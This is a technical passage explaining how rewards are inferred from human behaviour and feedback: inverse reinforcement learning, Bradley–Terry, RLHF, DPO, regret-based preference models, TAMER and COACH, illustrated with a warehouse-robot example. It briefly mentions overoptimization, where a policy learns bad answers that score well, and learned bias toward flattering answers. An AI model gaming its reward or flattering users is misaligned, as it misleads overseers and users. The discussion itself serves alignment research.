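r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where λ is the weight the person gives to randomness, and v can be any function of the state. Whatever v we choose, the resulting reward produces π and has v as its value function. Counting the unknowns explains why. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. One number per state remains free.

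Observing a second demonstrator who has the same reward but a different discount factor, or whose actions have different effects, gives a second set of equations that the reward must satisfy. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two settings differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which doesn't affect the policy.

The two settings may differ enough to tell rewards apart in principle but be too similar to do so in practice. Suppose β = 1 and the yard is left out. With a discount factor of 0.5, the worker who minds the puddle would take the hall on 82 percent of trips and the worker who minds wet shoes on 43 percent, so a few dozen trips would tell them apart. With a discount factor of 0.89, the figures would be 95.4 and 95.2 percent, and it would take tens of thousands of trips. Cao and colleagues likewise warn that the result can be unstable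 when the combined equations are close to having more than one solution.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and to pairs of experts who differ only in their discount factors. A learner that can choose the environments may not need many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for which the number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Choosing environments is easier in a simulator or a laboratory than in a warehouse, where rebuilding the floor to study one worker is impractical.

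### When the behavioral model is wrong

The worker who took the hall nine times and the wet floor once implied a penalty of about 3.1 if β is 1 and 5.3 if β is 0.5. This difference could change what a robot does. In a building where the only dry route takes eight moves, that route returns 4.78. The wet floor returns 5.9 under the lower penalty estimate and 3.7 under the higher one, so the robot crosses the wet floor if it assumes β = 1 but takes the dry route if it assumes β = 0.5.

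Yet Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β does not change the ranking of policies. The two results are compatible because the calculation above fixed the shelf's reward at 10, which put the whole error on the puddle's penalty. If the shelf's reward R is also unknown, the log-odds of choosing the hall are β(w − 0.09R), where w is the penalty for the puddle. Halving β then doubles both estimates, to 6.2 for the puddle and 20 for the shelf, and a robot with these values makes the same choices as one with 3.1 and 10.

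One advantage of fixing R is that a wrong β can show up in the data, for example in how often the worker goes through the yard.

Skalse and Abate's general condition is that a model tolerates an error exactly when the person's actual behavior is always what the model would predict for some reward equivalent to the person's own. The model must also be able to find an equivalent reward when there is no error. A model tolerates a wrong β because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards, which doesn't affect how they rank policies. Which other errors it tolerates depends on whether "equivalent" rewards are those with the same best policies or those that rank all policies in the same order.

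| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking is usually unknown even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

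If we only want the best policy, the Boltzmann-rational model is fairly robust to wrong assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses actions. But it can fail when the demonstrator follows a maximum causal entropy policy, because they may prefer a slightly worse action that leaves more choices open later.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about where actions lead. Even a tiny error in either can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two rewards nearly unrelated. As before, this is the worst case over all possible rewards. If the only rewards are at the puddle and the shelf and the true penalty is 4, a robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.8 when the worker's is 0.9 will infer a penalty of 4.7, a fairly small error.

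Some error in the discounting is hard to avoid. Standard models assume exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor, but much behavioral research suggests that people discount *hyperbolically*, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that all earlier work on identifying rewards assumed exponential discounting.

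Small errors in the record of a person's behavior can also mislead a learner. Someone with faint preferences acts almost at random, so a few miscounted trips can reverse the preference the learner infers. Skalse and Abate showed that this problem affects every model in which behavior varies continuously with the reward. Requiring a minimum reward size doesn't solve it, because shaping can make a reward larger without making the preferences stronger.

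A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose tape closes off the wet floor six days out of seven, and the robot doesn't know. A worker with a β of 1 who doesn't mind puddles will cross on 71 percent of the days when the floor is open, or about 10 percent of all days. The robot sees about nine trips down the hall for each one across the wet floor and infers a penalty of 3.1, when the true penalty is zero. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, which found that wrong assumptions about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic.

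### Can simplicity separate values from mistakes?

So far the learner has had some model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner without one. It must infer both the person's reward and their *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behavior, including any biases.

When the planner is unknown, any reward fits any behavior, because some planner would produce that behavior from that reward. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the learner then does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret possible.

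An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Here are four explanations of a worker who always takes the hall:

| Explanation | What the worker wants | How the worker chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible | To reach the shelf and avoid the puddle | Takes the best route |
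| Reversed | To avoid the shelf and step in the puddle | Takes the worst route |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Takes the hall whatever the reward |
| Self-satisfied | To do whatever the worker in fact does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

A planner and a reward together determine the behavior, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the behavior alone. The indifferent and self-satisfied explanations add only a line or two of code to the program for the behavior, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The reversed explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally complex.

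The result depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could express the sensible explanation in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which short programs can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign.

They argue, but don't prove, that for real people the sensible explanation is more complex than the indifferent and self-satisfied ones, because it would have to describe every human bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and one person's view can change after hearing an argument. An explanation has to specify all of this, and the behavior alone doesn't determine how.

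Even if this part of the argument is wrong and the sensible explanation is the simplest of all, its reverse would be nearly as simple. A robot that acted on the reversed explanation would work against everything the person wanted.

### What else could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about each other's motives and mistakes even though the theorem applies to human observers too.

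IRL methods already contain assumptions of this kind, and some are hard to object to. If β were −1, nine trips down the hall and one across the wet floor would imply a penalty of 0.9 − 2.2 = −1.3. The worker would like crossing the wet floor but usually choose the hall, the worse route. This fits the data as well as a penalty of 3.1, and we reject it only because we assume that people tend to get what they want. But that assumption gives only the sign of β, and choosing between 3.1 and 5.3 requires knowing the size of β too.

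Asking the worker what they value runs into the same problem, because an answer is also behavior, and the learner needs a model of how answers relate to values. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

A learner could also infer people's biases from data. It could watch people in tasks where it knows what they want, such as games with a stated score, and see how they fall short. This too requires a normative assumption, that people have the same biases when they play for points as when they pursue their own goals. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a behavioral model and a reward in separate steps. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) write in *Human irrationality* that the benefit over assuming noisy rationality was very limited. Shah's group blamed their neural network, which planned less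 reliably than an exact calculation, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea.

Chan and colleagues asked how much a perfect model of someone's biases would help in inferring their reward. They simulated biased people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time, for example by exaggerating the chance of good outcomes or shortening the planning horizon. In small random worlds with 64 possible rewards, they tested whether a robot that knew the bias could infer the reward. With enough data, every type of bias except a form of loss aversion had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behavior did.

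A driving simulation shows how this can happen. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever of four rewards they had, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about which one it was. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The robot typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50 percent after watching a three-step driver and 25 percent, no better than guessing, after watching a seven-step one. The warehouse worker's occasional mistakes are informative in the same way.

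When the robot wrongly assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the person's behavior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because a larger one was beyond their planning horizon. The robot concluded that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one. In many cases, the robot made better inferences when it knew the type of bias but not its exact strength than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality.

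This last finding is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems, under which a slightly wrong discount factor can ruin the inference. The theorems cover the worst case over all rewards, while Chan and colleagues averaged over a small set of rewards. In their random worlds, only three states could give a reward. Real problems probably fall between the two, depending on how much the learner knows in advance about where rewards can occur.

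The simulations don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the researchers chose each simulated person's bias and could tell the robot what it was. Chan and colleagues point out that with real people, experimenters would have no independent record of the true reward to check the robot's answer against. They would have to infer the reward themselves, using their own assumptions about human biases.

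## How is a reward model learned from people's judgments?

A judgment is also behavior, so a learner that relies on judgments still needs a behavioral model. Judgments are useful because people can judge things they can't do. A person can't demonstrate a four-legged walk to a robot, but can watch two short clips and say which walk looks better. For text, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

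A supervisor could score each clip instead, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. When software supplied error-free feedback, a network that learned to predict comparisons still did much better on simulated robot tasks than one that learned to predict exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

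### From comparisons to scores

Turning comparisons into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. Most reward models use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, every option has a hidden strength p, which is greater than zero, and a judge prefers option i to option j with probability

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and divide top and bottom by exp(rᵢ), this becomes

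P(i over j) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))] = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

Suppose a supervisor watches recordings of two trips from the dock, and each trip's score is its return. The trip through the hall has a return of 8.1 and the trip across the wet floor 5, so the supervisor should prefer the hall with probability σ(8.1 − 5) = σ(3.1) ≈ 0.96. The same formula described the worker's own choice of route, with β = 1.

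Learning uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that make the supervisor's actual choices likely. The probability of a whole set of independent choices is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimize:

Loss = −Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With scores of 8.1 for the hall and 5 for the wet floor, the loss is 0.04 if the supervisor picks the hall and 3.14 if the supervisor picks the wet floor. Each comparison pushes on the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the option the supervisor rejected. Picking the wet floor therefore pushes the scores together about 22 times as hard as picking the hall pushes them apart. If the supervisor picks the hall in nine comparisons out of ten, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2, the same difference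 that nine trips out of ten implied earlier.

If all ten comparisons favor the hall, a bigger gap between the scores always fits the data better, so training would keep widening the gap without some restraint. Christiano and colleagues penalized large network weights. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people sometimes misclick no matter how obvious the right answer is. This assumption caps the predicted probability at 95 percent, however large the gap in scores.

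The model can't represent every pattern of choices. If someone usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores fits their choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. The loss also treats each judgment as independent, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that people's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row.

### What comparisons leave open

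Only differences between scores affect the loss. Add 100 to every trip from the dock and the predictions stay the same.

Comparisons leave more undetermined with language models, because people normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a tax question 2 and 1, and two poems about a goldfish 52 and 51. It fits the comparisons exactly as well as a model that gives the tax answers the same scores but scores the poems 2 and 1. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the differences within a prompt, so no number of comparisons within prompts can determine those constants.

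Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. They show that equivalent reward functions predict the same choices and, under the usual training objective, have the same best policy. The missing constant therefore doesn't affect which answer a model learns to give to a prompt. It does matter if a developer compares scores across prompts. For example, a rule that keeps every answer scoring above 10 would keep both poems and throw out both tax answers, whatever their quality.

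### Backflips and Atari games

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons in small problems, often with hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues scaled this up to deep neural networks. Their agents needed up to thousands of hours of experience, so using people's feedback directly as the reward would have taken far too much human time. Instead, the researchers used people's comparisons to train a network to predict the reward, and those comparisons covered less than 1 percent of what the agents did.

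Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and learned from the predicted reward. A person compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. The system kept retraining the reward model on all the choices so far, scoring each clip by the sum of its predicted rewards. It trained several reward models and picked pairs of clips on which the models disagreed, although on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

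On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with a reward learned from 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from software that always preferred the clip with more true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, probably because the learned reward was better shaped, in that it rewarded behavior that usually leads to true reward. On the Ant task, agents did better with people's comparisons than with the software's because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

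Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. Agents improved substantially on most games but often did worse than agents trained on the real score. On Qbert they never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, they beat the same kind of agent trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress toward passing another car. Small differences mean little because each result with human feedback comes from a single run.

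The most persuasive result comes from a task with no existing score to compare it with. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. It isn't clear how anyone would write a reward function for this behavior.

When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the method did poorly. The reward model had learned only from the behavior of unskilled agents and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

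### One training cycle for a language model

Rafailov and colleagues trace the standard procedure for language models to Ziegler and colleagues, who published it in 2019. Later projects used it for summaries, instruction following and chat, and it became known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A cycle has four steps:

1. *Sample.* Start with a model that has already been through fine-tuning on example answers, and have it generate two answers to each prompt.
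2. *Compare.* A person marks the better one. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, people ranked four to nine answers at once, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.
3. *Fit the reward model.* Take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs a single number at the end of an answer, and train it with the Bradley–Terry loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.
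4. *Optimize the policy.* Train the language model, typically with PPO, to produce answers that score well without drifting too far from where it started.

The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative. Both may be wrong, and the comparison is still useful.

In the last step, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) − τ log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term charges the model for making an answer more likely than it was at the start. Its average is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. (Papers usually call the strength of the penalty β. We write τ because β already stands for a person's reliability.)

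The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a robot starts by choosing between the hall and the wet floor with a coin flip, and a reward model correctly scores the hall 8.1 and the wet floor 5. After training with τ = 1, the robot takes the hall on 96 percent of trips. With τ = 10 it does so on 58 percent, and with τ = 0.1 on practically all of them. The result also depends on how the robot behaved before training. If it originally took the hall on 1 percent of trips, training with τ = 1 would raise that to only 18 percent.

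The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately. This limits *overoptimization*, in which the policy learns to give bad answers that score well. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

Teams often repeat the cycle because comparisons of an old model's answers become less useful as the model changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. It describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as small. Christiano's team estimated that 5,000 comparisons of Atari clips would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

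### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = τ log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + τ log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it adds up every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so Z(x) cancels, and the loss becomes

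−log σ( τ log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − τ log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

The DPO loss contains only probabilities that the language model already computes. Training needs a fixed set of comparisons, but no sampling, critic or reinforcement learning. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the strongest updates for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and it matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

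The paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". In the warehouse, with τ = 1, the robot went from taking the hall on 50 percent of trips to 95.7 percent. Its *implicit reward* is log(0.957/0.5) = 0.65 for the hall and log(0.043/0.5) = −2.45 for the wet floor. The difference of 3.1 matches the difference between the true returns. Both rewards are lower than the true returns by 7.45, which is log Z, the constant that comparisons cannot determine.

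So the policy contains a reward in the sense that anyone with both the trained model and the starting model can calculate which reward would make the trained model optimal. This doesn't mean that part of the network evaluates answers before giving them. The same calculation works for any policy, and for an unchanged copy of the starting model it gives every answer an implicit reward of zero. In IRL terms, τ log Z is the soft value of the prompt, and the implicit reward is the soft advantage of the whole answer.

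Rafailov and colleagues also proved that every class of equivalent reward functions has a member of this form, so writing the reward this way loses no generality. However, basic DPO learns only from answers collected before training, and as the Pong agents showed, feedback from the start of training can miss what matters later.

### Reward models that write before they score

An ordinary reward model takes an answer and outputs a number. A *generative* reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict. A typical prompt contains a question and two answers, with instructions to give a short explanation and then a verdict. One well-known version also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which can sway a judge. Some of these models were trained specifically to judge, while others are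 ordinary chat models whose judgments replace people's.

Researchers compare reward models on benchmarks. The first, RewardBench, includes pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and measures how often the model ranks that answer higher. Later benchmarks include RewardBench 2, released in 2025, and others that cover more languages, mathematical reasoning, images and agents that use computers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that generative reward models tend to do worse on such tests than ordinary ones. However, the generative models it cites date from 2024 and 2025, and language models have become much better at reasoning since, so this may no longer be true. Nikulkov's tests in 2026 showed that ordinary reward models also still have room for improvement.

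People can also label each step of the reasoning in an answer, for example as correct, neutral or incorrect. A *process reward model* learns from these labels, so it can penalize a mistake at the step where it occurs.

### Other choices people make

Comparing clips is only one of the ways people reveal what they want. They also push a robot away, switch it off or tell it what to avoid. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices. To interpret an action, a robot needs to know which options the person had and which robot behavior each option amounts to. The probability of choosing option c is then

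P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the behavior that c amounts to)

Bradley–Terry is the case with two clips as options and β = 1. Here is how the idea applies to the warehouse:

| What the person does | Options | What the robot can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the hall clip over the wet-floor clip | The two clips | The hall is better than the wet floor |
| Walks down the hall | Every route | The hall is better than every other route |
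| Pushes the robot toward the hall | Every possible push | The new path is better than those other pushes would give |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping here is better than carrying on |
| Says "keep out of the puddle" | Everything the person might have said | Dry routes are better than what other instructions would lead to |
| Writes −4 for the wet floor | Other reward functions | The resulting behavior is good in the original building |

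What a correction implies about the reward depends as much on the worker's options as on the action they chose. Suppose the robot turns toward the wet floor and the worker switches it off at the dock, where it earns 0. Carrying on would have returned 9 − w, where w is the penalty for the puddle, so a reliable worker must think that w is more than 9. If the worker had instead pushed the robot into the hall, for a return of 8.1, they would only have to think that w is more than 0.9. But if the worker could have pushed the robot and switched it off anyway, no value of w explains the choice, because 8.1 is better than 0. So if a reliable worker switches the robot off, either they were too far away to push it or something is wrong with the whole trip.

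Jeon and colleagues call the decision about which kind of feedback to give a *meta-choice*, and show that it is itself informative. They also acknowledge a risk in this approach. The options are known in a comparison, but the robot has to infer them for most other actions, and a wrong inference can produce a worse reward.

If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward, and not on the other pieces, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind of feedback would be most informative. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had already used this order, starting with demonstrations and adding comparisons during training.

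### Do several kinds of feedback help?

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gave a value to a group of similar situations and actions. Each reward model learned from 10,000 examples of one kind of feedback and was then used to train a new agent.

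Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in many environments. The two kinds of description generally did best and were less affected when the researchers added errors. In some environments, such as the Ant robot, no kind of feedback did nearly as well as training on the true reward.

Software generated all the feedback from the true reward or from expert agents, so these results are better evidence about the learning algorithms than about people. Descriptions benefited most from this simulation because the software averaged the true rewards in each group, and a person would struggle to supply 10,000 such averages.

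Metz and colleagues also averaged the six reward models. For one running robot, the combined model did as well as the best single kind of feedback, but for a walking robot it did no better than the single kinds did on average. Their early tests suggested that combining a few selected kinds works better than combining all six.

Reward models that agreed closely with the true reward did not reliably produce better agents. On the Humanoid robot, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated poorly with the true reward, while on the Ant robot, agents performed weakly even though the correlation was high. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on reward-model benchmarks, which also test a model's scores rather than the agents trained on them.

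### Reward, regret or something else

The usual loss assumes that people compare clips by how much reward each contains. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but ends before it hits, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because the scrape lowers the reward in the second, but most people would surely prefer the second.

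They propose that people judge by regret. When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the value of a state under the best policy. The speeding car has high regret because its situation gets much worse. When luck is involved, regret depends on the decision and not the outcome, so buying a lottery ticket is still a mistake if the ticket wins.

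For two complete trips from the same dock, the models agree, and both give the hall a 96 percent chance against the wet floor. They differ on shorter clips:

| Clips | If people judge by reward | If people judge by regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First move into the hall vs. first move into the yard | 50% prefer the hall | 69% prefer the hall |
| Last move to the shelf vs. first move into the hall | Almost 100% prefer the shelf | 50% prefer the shelf |

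Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of clips from a grid world with a known reward. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward and led to reward functions that produced better policies. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the right optimal policies, while comparisons based on summed reward can fail to, for example when each clip is a single step. The regret model assumes that people recognize good play when they see it, which is doubtful in tasks they don't know well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds a third candidate, the change in expected return over a clip, which also fits human choices better than summed reward.

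Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain why the usual method works even if people judge by regret. In that case, the "reward" it learns is actually the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each state. As with the shaped rewards described earlier, a robot that trains on exact advantages still behaves optimally, and it learns more easily.

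Problems arise when the best action doesn't score exactly 0. Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal whether a model scores every move 2 too high. With that error, the hall's three moves have a discounted total of 5.42 and the yard's four moves have 6.07, so the robot takes the longer route. If the scores around a closed path add up to more than zero, the robot may never finish. Knox and colleagues recommend taking the action with the highest learned advantage, which avoids both problems and needs no further reinforcement learning.

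Their account also makes sense of the usual way of training chatbots, which treats each answer as if the conversation ended there, even though an answer affects what the user says next. This would be shortsighted if the scores were rewards. But if they are advantages, they already take the rest of the conversation into account, and the model only has to pick the answer with the highest score.

Some judgments fit neither model. People tend to favor longer answers, certain kinds of formatting and answers that agree with them, and they can give too much weight to an answer's opening. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that such biases easily pass into the finished model. A bias toward length is fairly easy to detect and correct, but a bias toward flattery is harder because the annotator may not notice it. Whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers is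 an open question, since a flattering answer would echo that person's views.

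## Does feedback depend on what the learner was already doing?

An annotator can compare two recorded clips without knowing which robot made them or how it usually behaves, but a trainer who spends an afternoon with one robot knows its usual behavior. If the trainer praises a move because it is better than what the robot used to do, the same move may get no praise an hour later, when the robot has improved. A learning algorithm that assumes each move has a fixed rating will misinterpret this change in feedback.

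### When praise is treated as a reward

The simplest way to use praise is to add it up like any other reward. Suppose the supervisor gives the warehouse robot +1 for each of the three moves down the hall, and the robot can now turn back. Walking straight to the shelf earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Shuttling between the hall and the corner forever earns 5.74 if the supervisor praises each step forward and ignores each step back. To make the loop earn less than the direct route, the supervisor would have to give a penalty of more than 0.71 each time the robot turned back.

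A *positive reward cycle* is a sequence of moves that ends where it began and brings a net gain. Potential-based shaping prevents such cycles, because the agent loses its bonus when it steps away. People don't seem to give feedback this way naturally. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. Each person saw 24 dogs make one move each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the responses along a loop that followed the path, cut through the garden and came back to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

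Most of these people thought that enough praise could outweigh a scolding. Ninety-two percent said that a dog would rather get two scoldings and then four praises than nothing at all.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that was programmed to improve over several days, whatever feedback it got. They praised correct steps less as the dog got better, but never stopped praising them entirely. On the last day, when the dog walked the loop, 24 of the 37 still gave it feedback that added up to a positive total.

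Tapering can also make a robot abandon behavior it has learned. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, cite an earlier finding that people stop rewarding an agent once it seems to have learned its task. Suppose the robot has come to expect a reward of 1 from the hall, and the supervisor, now satisfied, stays silent for the next three trips. If silence counts as 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.125. The robot may then switch to a worse route that the supervisor once praised faintly.

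### TAMER

TAMER, Knox and Stone's method, avoids the loops by never adding feedback up. It learns a function H that predicts the feedback f the trainer will give for an action. In the simplest case, with a separate entry for each state and action, the update is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η[f − H(s, a)]

The agent takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER's update is the temporal-difference update without the term for the next state, so the trainer has to do all the looking ahead. At the corner, the robot predicts 1 for moving to the shelf and 0 for turning back, so it goes to the shelf. It doesn't count the praise it could collect by turning back and coming forward again.

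The original version of TAMER also skips every step on which the trainer gives no feedback, so silence doesn't erase what the agent has already learned. When an agent makes many decisions per second, TAMER spreads each piece of feedback over several recent actions, because people take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react.

But TAMER still assumes that each action has one correct rating. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows how this assumption can cause problems when training a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward. One reward was less than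 TAMER had predicted for staying, so the prediction dropped below the one for driving. A trainer who gives less praise for a behavior the robot has already learned can therefore make it stop doing it.

### The same step from three dogs

Trainers might praise less over time because they get tired. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish this fatigue from a response to the learner's behavior. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Some people had a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green, others an "alright" dog that avoided it by a needlessly long route, and others a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route.

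After two rounds of this, every dog took the long route in the third round, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared the responses to the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Dog's earlier behavior | Change in the third round | Mean feedback | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | Improving | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Steady | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Degrading | −10.8 | −18 |

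The step was identical in all three groups, so a fixed rating for each action can't explain the difference. Fatigue can't easily explain it either, because all three groups were at the same stage of training, and a tired trainer might move the slider less but would be unlikely to switch from scolding to praise.

MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part, so the exact means are hard to rely on. The improving group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

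The numbers also don't match the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual choice. If they did, the steady dog would have received about 0, since it did what it always did, and the degrading dog would have received the lowest feedback. Regret, which compares behavior with the best possible policy, doesn't match them either. Under regret, the long route is a loss for every dog, which can't explain the praise for the improving one. Perhaps people compare a dog both with its past behavior and with what they asked for, so that a dog taking the long way for the third time is still disobeying even though it hasn't got worse.

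### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues nevertheless chose the advantage as their model of feedback, because it varies in roughly the way people's feedback does. Taking the yard has an advantage of +2.29 for a robot that used to cross the wet floor and −0.81 for one that used the hall, so a supervisor could sincerely praise the first robot and scold the second. The advantage also shrinks as a good choice becomes habitual. For a robot that chooses between the hall and the wet floor, the hall's advantage is 2.79 if the robot takes it on 10 percent of trips, 0.31 at 90 percent and 0 once it always does. Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback in much the same way, with bigger rewards for bigger improvements and fewer rewards as a habit forms.

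Their algorithm is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An actor-critic algorithm normally learns a value function to estimate advantages, but COACH uses the person's feedback directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. The policy doesn't change when there is no feedback, so a trainer can stop praising a good habit without the learner losing it.

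Suppose the policy turns a score for each route into a probability, with a learning rate of α = 0.1. If the robot takes the hall on 10 percent of trips and the supervisor responds with the exact advantage, 2.79, one trip down the hall raises the probability of taking it to 15.5 percent. If the robot already takes the hall on 90 percent of trips, the feedback for the same trip is only 0.31, and the probability rises to 90.06 percent.

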